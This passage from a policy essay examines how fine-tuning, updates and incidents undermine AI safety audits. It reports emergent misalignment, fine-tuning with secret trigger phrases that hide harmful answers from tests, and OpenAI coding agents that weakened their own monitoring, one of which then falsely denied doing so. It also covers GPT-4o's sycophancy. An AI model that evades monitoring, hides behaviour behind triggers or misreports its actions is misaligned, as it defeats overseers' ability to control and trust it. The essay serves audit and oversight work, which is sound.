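Without an agreed explanation, nobody can reliably predict the damage by reading the training data. Someone has to test the finished model.

### Experiments with ordinary data

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and then gave it 330 harmful instructions. Training on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the share of responses with the worst harmfulness score from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open model from Meta, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Deliberately training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, had a much larger effect, raising its share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

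Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have the same problem. Seth and colleagues cite studies that reproduced it in several families of open models, and warn that fine-tuning on harmless medical, legal or programming data can weaken refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on just 100 ordinary examples, models that had given no harmful answers on a standard test gave them more than 52% of the time. This happened even when the researchers picked the examples that conflicted least with the models' safety training.

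Medical versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, have also done worse on safety than the originals. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese, the 8-billion-parameter original scored 5.60 for safety and a medical version scored 4.50. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 6.40 to 4.85. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found problems beyond refusals, including biased judgments. A medical version of Qwen3-8B made them in 13 of 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details, compared with 6 of 40 for the original. With so few cases, that gap could be due to chance, but the medical version also did worse on every other safety measure.

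Other studies found no consistent harm from fine-tuning. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models were safer, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. In Google's MedGemma family, the small model was less safe than its counterpart and the large one was safer.

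In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 harmful questions. Harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes through the training data and then decreased. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-parameter models gave about as many harmful answers as before fine-tuning. The final version was usually also the best at its task, so a company would be most likely to use that one.

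Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the tests can give misleading results. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions replied to dangerous requests with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. An auditor who sees a bad score for a fine-tuned model should read some of its answers before concluding that its safeguards have failed.

Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, and the kind of training data is a poor predictor of how much they weaken. Most of this evidence comes from small open models, because outsiders can rarely retrain the most capable ones.

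### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the new data. Betley and colleagues, who first reported this in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, trained GPT-4o only to write insecure code. When people then asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes this finding, known as emergent misalignment, and the many later experiments that reproduced it.

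In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked the copies eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
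|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code clearly caused the two OpenAI models' loss of alignment, because training on secure code caused none. The Qwen models lost some alignment even after training on secure code, and their answers became much less coherent, so part of their decline may be a general side effect of fine-tuning. None of the four models became detectably worse at a test of general knowledge after training on insecure code, so a developer that checked only whether a new version was still capable would have missed the change in alignment.

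Domingues and colleagues tried 13 datasets on eight open models and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with weapons. They express each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse. If r is the rate of bad behaviour before training and r′ is the rate afterwards, the change is:

(r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r)

A model that deceives in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards scores 0.5, because it has moved halfway from 60% to 100%. The average score was 0.565 for the most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, and 0.001 for the least affected, Qwen3.8-27B. Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. Because of Qwen3.8's design, the training method left much of the model untouched, so its low score may not show real resistance.

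An auditor should be wary of a single score. On the eight questions that most researchers use, the models trained on insecure code averaged zero misaligned answers, although their discriminatory answers had increased by 0.18 on the scale above. Costa and Vicente found large effects from insecure code on the same eight questions, but they used different models and, for Qwen, a learning rate 20 times higher, so each training step changed the weights more. The same kind of data can therefore do very different amounts of damage. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and data only once, so some of the differences between their models may also be due to chance.

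The damage may be easy to repair. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that about 40 good examples were enough to realign a misaligned Qwen2.5-14B, although further training could make it misaligned again. But a company will repair the model only if it tests the new version and notices the problem.

### When the developer trains its own model

Developers' own fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that measured safety changed between the training stages of OLMo 3, an open model. A test partway through training is therefore weak evidence about the model that customers get.

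An auditor can't retest every version a large developer makes, but she can check whether the developer tested each one. She would first use the computers that run the models to list all the versions that customers or staff used during the year. She would then check that each version had test results and that the tests ran on those exact weights.

Suppose the company used 30 versions and tested 26. For the other four, an engineer wrote "minor update" and relied on older results. If the protocol requires a test for every version, the company broke it four times. If it lets engineers skip tests after minor updates but doesn't define "minor", it has a design flaw. The auditor could ask for evidence that the four updates were harmless, and the Qwen results above are a good reason not to accept "we only trained it on code" as evidence.

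The auditor's conclusion about this procedure can remain useful after the 30 versions are out of date. Customers have some reason to trust the next version too if the company reliably retests what it trains, keeps the same procedure, and uses good tests.

### When a customer trains the model

A developer that offers fine-tuning can check each customer's data, the finished model and the way the customer uses it. According to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, OpenAI tests every finished model in 13 categories of harmful content, such as hate, self-harm and illegal advice. If a model fails too many examples in any category, OpenAI blocks the customer from deploying it. According to *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft screens the data before training and tests the model afterwards.

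An auditor can test these controls in much the same way as a manufacturer's payment approvals. The auditor could match every fine-tuned model in use to a passed test and look for models that went into use after failing. They could also pose as a customer and submit harmful training jobs to see whether the service blocks them.

The auditor should also check the test's design. None of OpenAI's 13 categories is specific to biological weapons or cyberattacks, although the one for illegal acts could cover both. If the developer's protocol relies on trained refusals to prevent those harms, the auditor should ask whether the test has enough questions about them.

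Privacy can make a model harder to audit. Microsoft stores only the verdict, "deployable or not deployable", and doesn't keep the training data as part of the evaluation. A hospital would probably prefer this, but an auditor couldn't repeat the test from the verdict alone. The test may also change. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a dataset that used to produce a passing model now produced a failing one. This is only an anecdote, but a developer could prevent such confusion by recording each model's scores and the version of the test used.

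Screening fine-tuning data has serious limits. Qi and colleagues gave three moderation tools 100 plainly harmful examples, and none of the tools flagged more than 27% of the harmful answers. GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples, so better screening was already possible in 2023. But neither GPT-4 nor the other tools flagged a set of ten examples that contained nothing harmful and trained the model to be obedient. Fine-tuning on those ten raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%.

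Testing the finished model catches some of what data screening misses, but an attacker can hide harmful changes from the test. Qi and colleagues trained a model that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of test questions, and to 63.3% of the same questions when they added a secret phrase. A standard test wouldn't include the phrase, so it would have missed most of the problem.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning, and let it investigate. The agent detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tuning jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. An agent that could only run a standard safety test detected 19.4% at the same false alarm rate. The 1% figure comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models, so the true rate could easily be higher.

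Even with a 1% false alarm rate, most flagged jobs would be harmless if attacks are rare. Suppose customers submit 10,000 jobs and ten are harmful. The agent would catch about six of the ten and wrongly flag about 100 others, so someone would have to investigate more than 100 customers to find about six attackers. Egler and colleagues also found it hard to judge harmless jobs that slightly weaken a model's safety, which are probably much more common than attacks.

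A developer can also mix safety examples into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 of them to Alpaca, the share of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. That was still well above the original model's 5.5%, and doubling the number of safety examples didn't help further.

Filters outside the model are more durable, because fine-tuning doesn't change them. Microsoft applies filters by default to all the OpenAI models it hosts except the speech-transcription model Whisper. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may also block users whose activity in biology or chemistry looks risky. An auditor's finding that a filter works can still hold after fine-tuning, but only if the filter is on for the customer's version and can recognise that version's harmful answers. Egler and colleagues tested attacks in which a model learns to answer in a code, which ordinary moderation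 tools may not understand. The auditor should therefore test the filter on some fine-tuned models as well as on the original.

OpenAI is ending this kind of fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers for self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will work until OpenAI retires the original models, which it will do on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Few of these fine-tuned models may be left for an auditor to examine when the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

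Microsoft extended GPT-4o fine-tuning for its existing customers in 2026. An auditor hired by OpenAI might have no right to see Microsoft's records of those customers' fine-tuning jobs. The audit report should state whether it covers versions of the model that customers train on another company's service.

### When anyone can download the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't retest every version or even find out how many exist. According to *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), people had published about 2,700 labelled derivatives of just four small open models on Hugging Face, including some whose makers had deliberately removed the model's refusals. Nobody has a count of the versions that people keep private.

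The developer's filters don't protect the downloaded copies either. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) points out that a filter covers a deployment, "not the released weights". Its experiments also produced models that looked as safe as the originals in every ordinary test, but further training could still make them harmful. An auditor who only questions a model before release could pass one whose refusals are easy to remove.

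Some developers and researchers try to make models tamper-resistant, so that removing the safeguards takes much more training. *TamperBench* (2026) cites a review which found that the inventors of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but that the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. In *TamperBench*'s own tests, current defences that work through safety training were largely unsuccessful. This is a good reason to have an outsider test any claim of tamper resistance before a release depends on it.

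A more promising idea is to remove dangerous material from the original training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, argues that this can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open models. It should work better than trying to delete the knowledge afterwards, since Seth and colleagues cite research in which light fine-tuning brought back hazardous behaviour after such deletion.

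Filtering the training data has limits too. Someone with the missing material can train the model on it or paste it into a conversation. The developer has to filter before the main training run, so the method can't fix an existing model. It also suits some risks better than others. A developer can leave out papers on making a virus more dangerous, but a model that is good at fixing security flaws will know a lot about exploiting them.

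For an open model, an auditor can check the decision to release it and the tests behind that decision. Google released the weights of its Gemma 4 models in 2026, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that the company ran its safety tests without filters and kept to the commitments in its safety protocol. An auditor could confirm that the tests were run on the published weights before the release, and that the right people approved the result. If the developer also claims to have filtered its training data, the auditor could search a sample of that data for material the filter should have removed.

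An adequacy reviewer would ask whether the developer tested the kinds of modified models an attacker could produce. Suppose a model refuses 99% of questions about biological weapons, but gives useful answers to most of them after a few hours of fine-tuning. The original refusal rate is then nearly irrelevant to whether the developer should publish the weights. Testing without filters is a sensible start, but the testers should also remove the trained refusals and fine-tune the model on the dangerous subject.

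The auditor also needs to do this before the release, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it when an auditor finds a flaw.

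## How do updates and new uses make an audit out of date?

An audit can go out of date even if no customer fine-tunes the model, because the developer keeps changing the system and people keep finding new uses for it. The table gives a hypothetical example of each kind of change.

| What changes | Example | A finding that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, through the developer's own updates | The developer retrains a chatbot to sound friendlier | The model challenges users' bad ideas |
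| Hidden instructions, which the developer places before every conversation | An engineer tells the model never to lecture users | The model warns people about risky plans |
| Filters | Staff exempt a large customer from a filter | Every conversation goes through the filter |
| Tools and permissions | A model that could only read email can now send it | A hijacked model can't do much harm |
| Serving software, which runs the model on the developer's computers | Engineers move some traffic to a new type of chip | Customers get the same answers as the auditor |
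| Scale | Use grows from 100,000 conversations a day to 10 million | Serious failures are rare |
| Users | Teenagers take up a product designed for lawyers | The safeguards suit the people who use it |
| Methods of drawing out abilities | A hobbyist publishes software that helps the model plan and retry | The model can't carry out a cyberattack |

Growth in use can make an audit's finding out of date even if the model behaves exactly as before. If the model gives a seriously harmful answer once in a million conversations, it will give one every ten days on average at 100,000 conversations a day, and ten every day at ten million.

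Better methods of using a model can also make an audit out of date. Suppose a model completes 5% of an auditor's hacking tasks in March, and 40% in June with software written by a hobbyist. The developer's records would show no change to the model between the two tests. The March score was accurate for the methods available then, but a decision to release the model because of it may now look wrong.

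New uses are common enough that Anthropic revises its rules for customers every year. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that Claude models took on longer and more independent work over the past year. Anthropic also saw propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The new rules add controls for physical actions Claude takes by itself, a use that an auditor might not have thought to test a year earlier.

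Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how quickly such changes can happen and how many of the resulting problems a yearly auditor could have caught.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

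OpenAI had combined several training changes, each of which had looked good alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the new version anyway. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the hidden instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

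The sycophantic version was in use for about five days, so an auditor who tested ChatGPT on one random day of the year would have had roughly a 1 in 70 chance of encountering it. But an auditor could have found part of the cause much earlier by comparing OpenAI's published rules for its models, which discourage sycophancy, with its release procedure, which didn't include a test for it. An auditor who checked only whether staff had run the required tests would have passed the release.

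OpenAI also learned that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year before. Flattery could do much more harm to someone thinking of stopping their medication than to someone who wants a recipe. So tests that were good enough for how people used ChatGPT in 2024 might have been too narrow by 2025, even without the update.

### Grok's instructions

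Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's hidden instructions to stop it from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation, a change xAI blamed on an employee.

Early on 14 May, someone changed the instructions again. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), a New York Times reporter first documented the behaviour that day. Two days later, xAI said the change was unauthorised and that it had restored the earlier instructions.

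xAI already had a review process for such changes, but whoever made this one got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised extra checks, a monitoring team working around the clock, and publication of Grok's instructions.

On the night of 7 July, an update to other code restored old instructions for Grok, including one not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI's staff noticed the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours before the company took Grok offline, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), xAI credited X's users with helping it identify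 problems quickly.

An auditor who tested Grok at a random hour of the year would have had about a 1 in 550 chance of testing it during those 16 hours. The weak review process would have been much easier to find. In March or April, an auditor could have asked who approved the February change and whether one employee could still make another like it. Asking might well have prevented the May incident.

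The July incident would have been harder to prevent. In June, an auditor might have confirmed that a second person reviewed every edit to the instructions and still missed the danger, because a change to different code brought the old text back. To catch that, the company would have had to review the full text that reaches the model, not just the file that staff normally edit.

Even if an auditor has the full text of a chatbot's instructions and it hasn't changed, they can't infer that the chatbot behaves as it did before. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the instructions hadn't changed. xAI may have altered Grok's behaviour in some other way.

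### Faults in serving Claude

In August 2025, some of Anthropic's customers began to get worse answers even though the company had not meant to change its models. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, the company traced the problem to three faults in its serving software:

- From 5 August, the software sent 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to the way Anthropic spread its traffic made this worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
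- From 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code.
- In late August, engineers removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying fault. The workaround had been hiding another fault, which sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word.

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and didn't investigate until late in the month. It finished correcting the routing on its own platforms on 16 September, six weeks after the fault began. The company's tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

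These faults affected the quality of the answers, and Anthropic did not report any failure of its safeguards. But a similar fault could affect a classifier that screens for weapons questions, and users wouldn't complain about answers that the classifier should have blocked.

An auditor who tested once a year would probably have missed all three faults. If she had sent 100 separate questions to Sonnet 4 while the software was misrouting 0.8% of requests, she would have had about a 55% chance of getting at least one misrouted answer, but one slightly worse answer in 100 wouldn't have stood out. Through Google's cloud, where the misrouted share stayed below 0.0004%, she would almost certainly have received no misrouted answers.

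She could, however, have asked whether Anthropic tested the live system continuously. It didn't, and after the incident it promised to start.

### Agents that weakened monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents doing internal coding work had weakened the monitoring that the company uses to catch misbehaving agents. OpenAI dates one of the two main incidents to 3 October and discovered the other on 6 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, the agent treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, and one agent then falsely told the user that it had not done so.

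OpenAI disclosed the incidents on 20 October and did not rate them among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The company said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

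A yearly auditor would have had the best chance of catching this case out of the four. Using records the agents can't edit, she could compare a list of every program that runs AI agents with the monitoring logs and find any program without monitoring, including some that nobody had noticed for months. She should also check whether the company's approval rules apply to changes an agent makes, because many such rules were written assuming that a person makes the changes.

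Even if she had confirmed on 2 October that every program had working monitoring, her finding could have been out of date by 3 October.

### Protocols that change between audits

The safety protocol that an auditor checks against can also change. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a major rewrite of the company's protocol on 15 April 2025, nine days before OpenAI began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o.

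OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. After it rewrote its system for evaluating AI risks, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also stopped testing specifically for persuasive ability and added categories for models that might copy themselves or hide what they can do, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

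Suppose an auditor is checking OpenAI's compliance for all of 2025. Releasing a high-risk model with strong safeguards, or skipping a persuasion test, would have broken the company's rules in March but not in May.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. An auditor who checks only that document could miss OpenAI breaking a promise it made in the Preparedness Framework, which also covers internal practices beyond what the law requires.

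The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions of the policy that have taken effect since September 2023. The first lasted 13 months. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy about every five weeks, but the July version was still current on 2 December.

A change to a developer's safety policy can change the standard an auditor must apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise on 24 February 2026, so an auditor covering 2026 would have to judge a January release by a stricter rule than a March release.

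Anthropic's separate list of safety goals changes too. In February 2026, the company set itself the goal of matching, through its own work, the combined results of all the outsiders it rewards for finding ways past its weapons classifiers. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met the goal on 6 October and removed it from the current list on 19 October. An auditor who read only the current list in December wouldn't know that the goal had existed.

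Developers often have good reasons to change their protocols, and a protocol that never changed would soon require tests designed for obsolete models. Anthropic makes the auditor's work easier by archiving old goals and publishing marked-up copies of its policy that show what changed. Every developer should do this, since an auditor can't check whether a developer kept its earlier commitments without the text that set them out.

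### Illustration: a control that changes in July

A change to a safety procedure during the year also weakens the auditor's sample. Suppose a developer requires two engineers to approve every edit to a chatbot's hidden instructions, then replaces one of them with an AI reviewer on 1 July. The auditor checks 25 edits from across the year and finds no failures, but 12 of those edits were made before the change, so only 13 test the new procedure.

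If the control had stayed the same, the formula for clean samples would give 72% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time. But the auditor has tested two different controls:

- Two engineers: 1 − 0.95^12 = 46% confidence
- One engineer and an AI: 1 − 0.95^13 = 49% confidence

To be 72% confident about each version of the control, the auditor would need to check 25 edits from each half of the year, or 50 in all. If the developer changed the control every month, she would need to check 300. If she checked only two edits from each month, she would be about 10% confident about each version.

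She could combine the samples if she had a good reason to think that the two versions fail equally often. She doesn't have one here, because an AI reviewer may miss different things than an engineer would.

### Illustration: how long a finding lasts

Brundage and colleagues write that an audit finding should lapse automatically when one of its key assumptions stops being true. We can use simple probability to estimate roughly how soon that might happen.

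Suppose material changes arrive at random, at an average rate of one a month, and each one voids the auditor's finding. The chance that the finding still holds after t months is:

e^(−t)

Here, e is about 2.718. The chance falls to one half after 0.69 months, or 21 days. Averaged over the 12 months until the next audit, the finding is true of the live system for this share of the time:

(1 − e^(−12)) ÷ 12 = 8%

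The finding lasts an average of one month out of 12. Illinois gives developers 30 days after receiving an audit report to publish a summary, and by then about 63% of such findings would already have lapsed.

The result depends heavily on how often material changes occur.

| Average rate of material changes | Half of findings lapse within | Share of the year a finding holds, with yearly audits |
|---|---|---|
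| Twelve a year | 21 days | 8% |
| Five a year | 51 days | 20% |
| One a year | 253 days | 63% |
| One every three years | About two years | 85% |

Nobody has measured how often models change after release, but OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly its first year. That count leaves out other changes, such as new tools and filters, so the total was probably higher.

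However, not every change affects every finding. Making a model's tone friendlier, for example, doesn't affect whether the company stores its weights securely. Developers also tend to make many changes together when they launch a product, so the gaps between changes may be longer than the formula assumes. The 8% figure is a reasonable warning about findings on a model's behaviour, but too pessimistic for an audit as a whole.

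### Procedures change more slowly

Defenders of yearly audits can reply that a company changes its procedures much less often than its models. Brundage and colleagues include governance and safety culture among the parts of a developer that change more slowly and that auditors can study in depth from time to time.

At least one requirement in Anthropic's policy has lasted through its many versions. The first version, in 2023, required the company to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. GovAI notes that later versions kept this commitment, and the current policy still has it. If a company's release procedure changes materially once every three years, a yearly audit's finding about it will be accurate about 85% of the time.

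The incidents at OpenAI and xAI also support the reply. A yearly auditor would most likely have missed both the flattering GPT-4o and the antisemitic Grok, but she had a good chance of noticing that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy or that an employee could get around xAI's review.

A finding that a developer follows its procedures doesn't show that the procedures are good enough. OpenAI put GPT-4o through its usual review in April 2025 and still released a version that it had to withdraw.

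Companies are also likely to change a procedure just after it fails. OpenAI announced new release rules about a week after the GPT-4o update, and xAI promised new checks two days after the May incident. An audit of the old procedure then provides little evidence about the new one, which nobody outside the company has tested. At xAI, the next serious failure came less than eight weeks later.

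## Which changes should require a new review?

Large developers change their models too often for an auditor to start again after each change, so someone has to decide which changes are material, meaning large enough that people should stop relying on an earlier finding. Medical device regulators have the most developed answer.

### Plans for changing medical devices

The FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety. This process suits a pacemaker wire, but software that reads lung scans could improve each time its maker retrains it on new scans.

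FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes its future changes when it applies to sell the device. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

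- The description of modifications lists the planned changes. FDA wants a limited number, each specific enough to test.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It includes the results the new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, both one by one and together, and explains how the company will limit the risks.

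One of FDA's hypothetical examples is a monitor for intensive care that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. It gives too many false alarms, so the manufacturer plans to retrain it. Suppose the original monitor detects 90% of emergencies, and the plan allows a new version to detect at most two percentage points fewer. The retraining could turn out in several ways:

- False alarms fall, and tests show that detection is within the two-point margin. The manufacturer can release the update, tell users and file the results.
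- The new version can also predict an emergency before it starts, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. It must apply to FDA again, because the plan didn't include this use or a way to test it.
- The manufacturer can't get the type of reference data it promised to test against, so it uses another. It must apply again, even though the plan listed the change.

If a manufacturer departs from its plan, FDA can generally treat the device as adulterated and seize it.

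The plan makes later checks much easier because FDA's experts judge once, in advance, how good a new version has to be. After that, an auditor can do a compliance audit, checking whether the company ran the agreed test and got the agreed result.

### A real update

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, from scans. Its maker, IMVARIA, developed a second version under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the first. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity.

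*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team that includes IMVARIA staff, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version detected 44.6% of cases of the disease, compared with 41.0% for the old one, and was slightly better at ruling the disease out. The plan required evidence that the new version was no more than ten percentage points worse on either measure. For detection, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so the new version passed on that measure.

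Ten points is a generous margin. With the same statistical uncertainty, a version with a detection rate about five points lower could also have passed, even though it would have missed roughly one in eight of the cases that the old version found. The company based the margin on the uncertainty in the first version's results, which is a reason to test on more patients.

### How many manufacturers use these plans

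*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found authorised plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), only 72% of the plans publicly reported all the elements the researchers looked for.

Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, the highest share at one in six, and Innolitics, a consultancy, counted 30 among 295 from 2025. Those two years add up to 58 plans, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years, so the researchers must have counted differently.

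Dabek and colleagues couldn't identify what puts manufacturers off. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) suggest one possible reason. A plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when applying, and makers of innovative AI often can't foresee theirs. One of the researchers works for Philips, which sells medical devices, but the point is fair. The European Commission has proposed similar plans for devices in the EU, and Freyer and colleagues support them as a partial solution.

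A plan also doesn't help when a device gets worse without an update, for example because a hospital buys new scanners. *AEGIS* points out that FDA's database of adverse events can't pick up a gradual decline, because manufacturers don't have to report one.

Both problems are worse for a chatbot. The intensive care monitor has one purpose, so its maker can list what might go wrong, but people use a chatbot for almost anything. FDA staff have doubts about generative AI even within medicine. In *FDA Perspective*, a set of slides on mental health devices, Guerrieri (2025) asks how specific a plan's changes can be "given the nature of the technology".

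### What counts as a modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps diagnose patients. After a "substantial modification", the system must go through a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment don't count as substantial, much as under an FDA plan.

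Khan and Saeed (2026) explain in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that another company can take on the provider's duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by giving a general-purpose model a medical purpose. They also warn that the original developer may retrain the underlying model. A hospital's diagnostic tool could then behave differently even though nobody at the hospital had changed it.

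The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the amendments delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and by 12 months for products such as medical devices. They rolled back nothing already in force, so the definition of a substantial modification should still stand. But nobody will have to repeat an assessment after such a modification until December 2027 for the listed uses, or August 2028 for products.

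Most high-risk systems already on sale by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to put off changes, including ones that would make a system safer.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under different rules. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes the one-third figure as a rule of thumb for whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25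 operations, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of data. If a customer fine-tunes a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens, the total is:

6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18 operations

Under the EU's one-third rule, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. Yet Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on just ten examples. The rule sensibly spares small companies a large developer's paperwork, but it is no use for deciding when to test a model again.

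The rule also doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) treats any further training by that developer as part of the same model's life, "never a new model".

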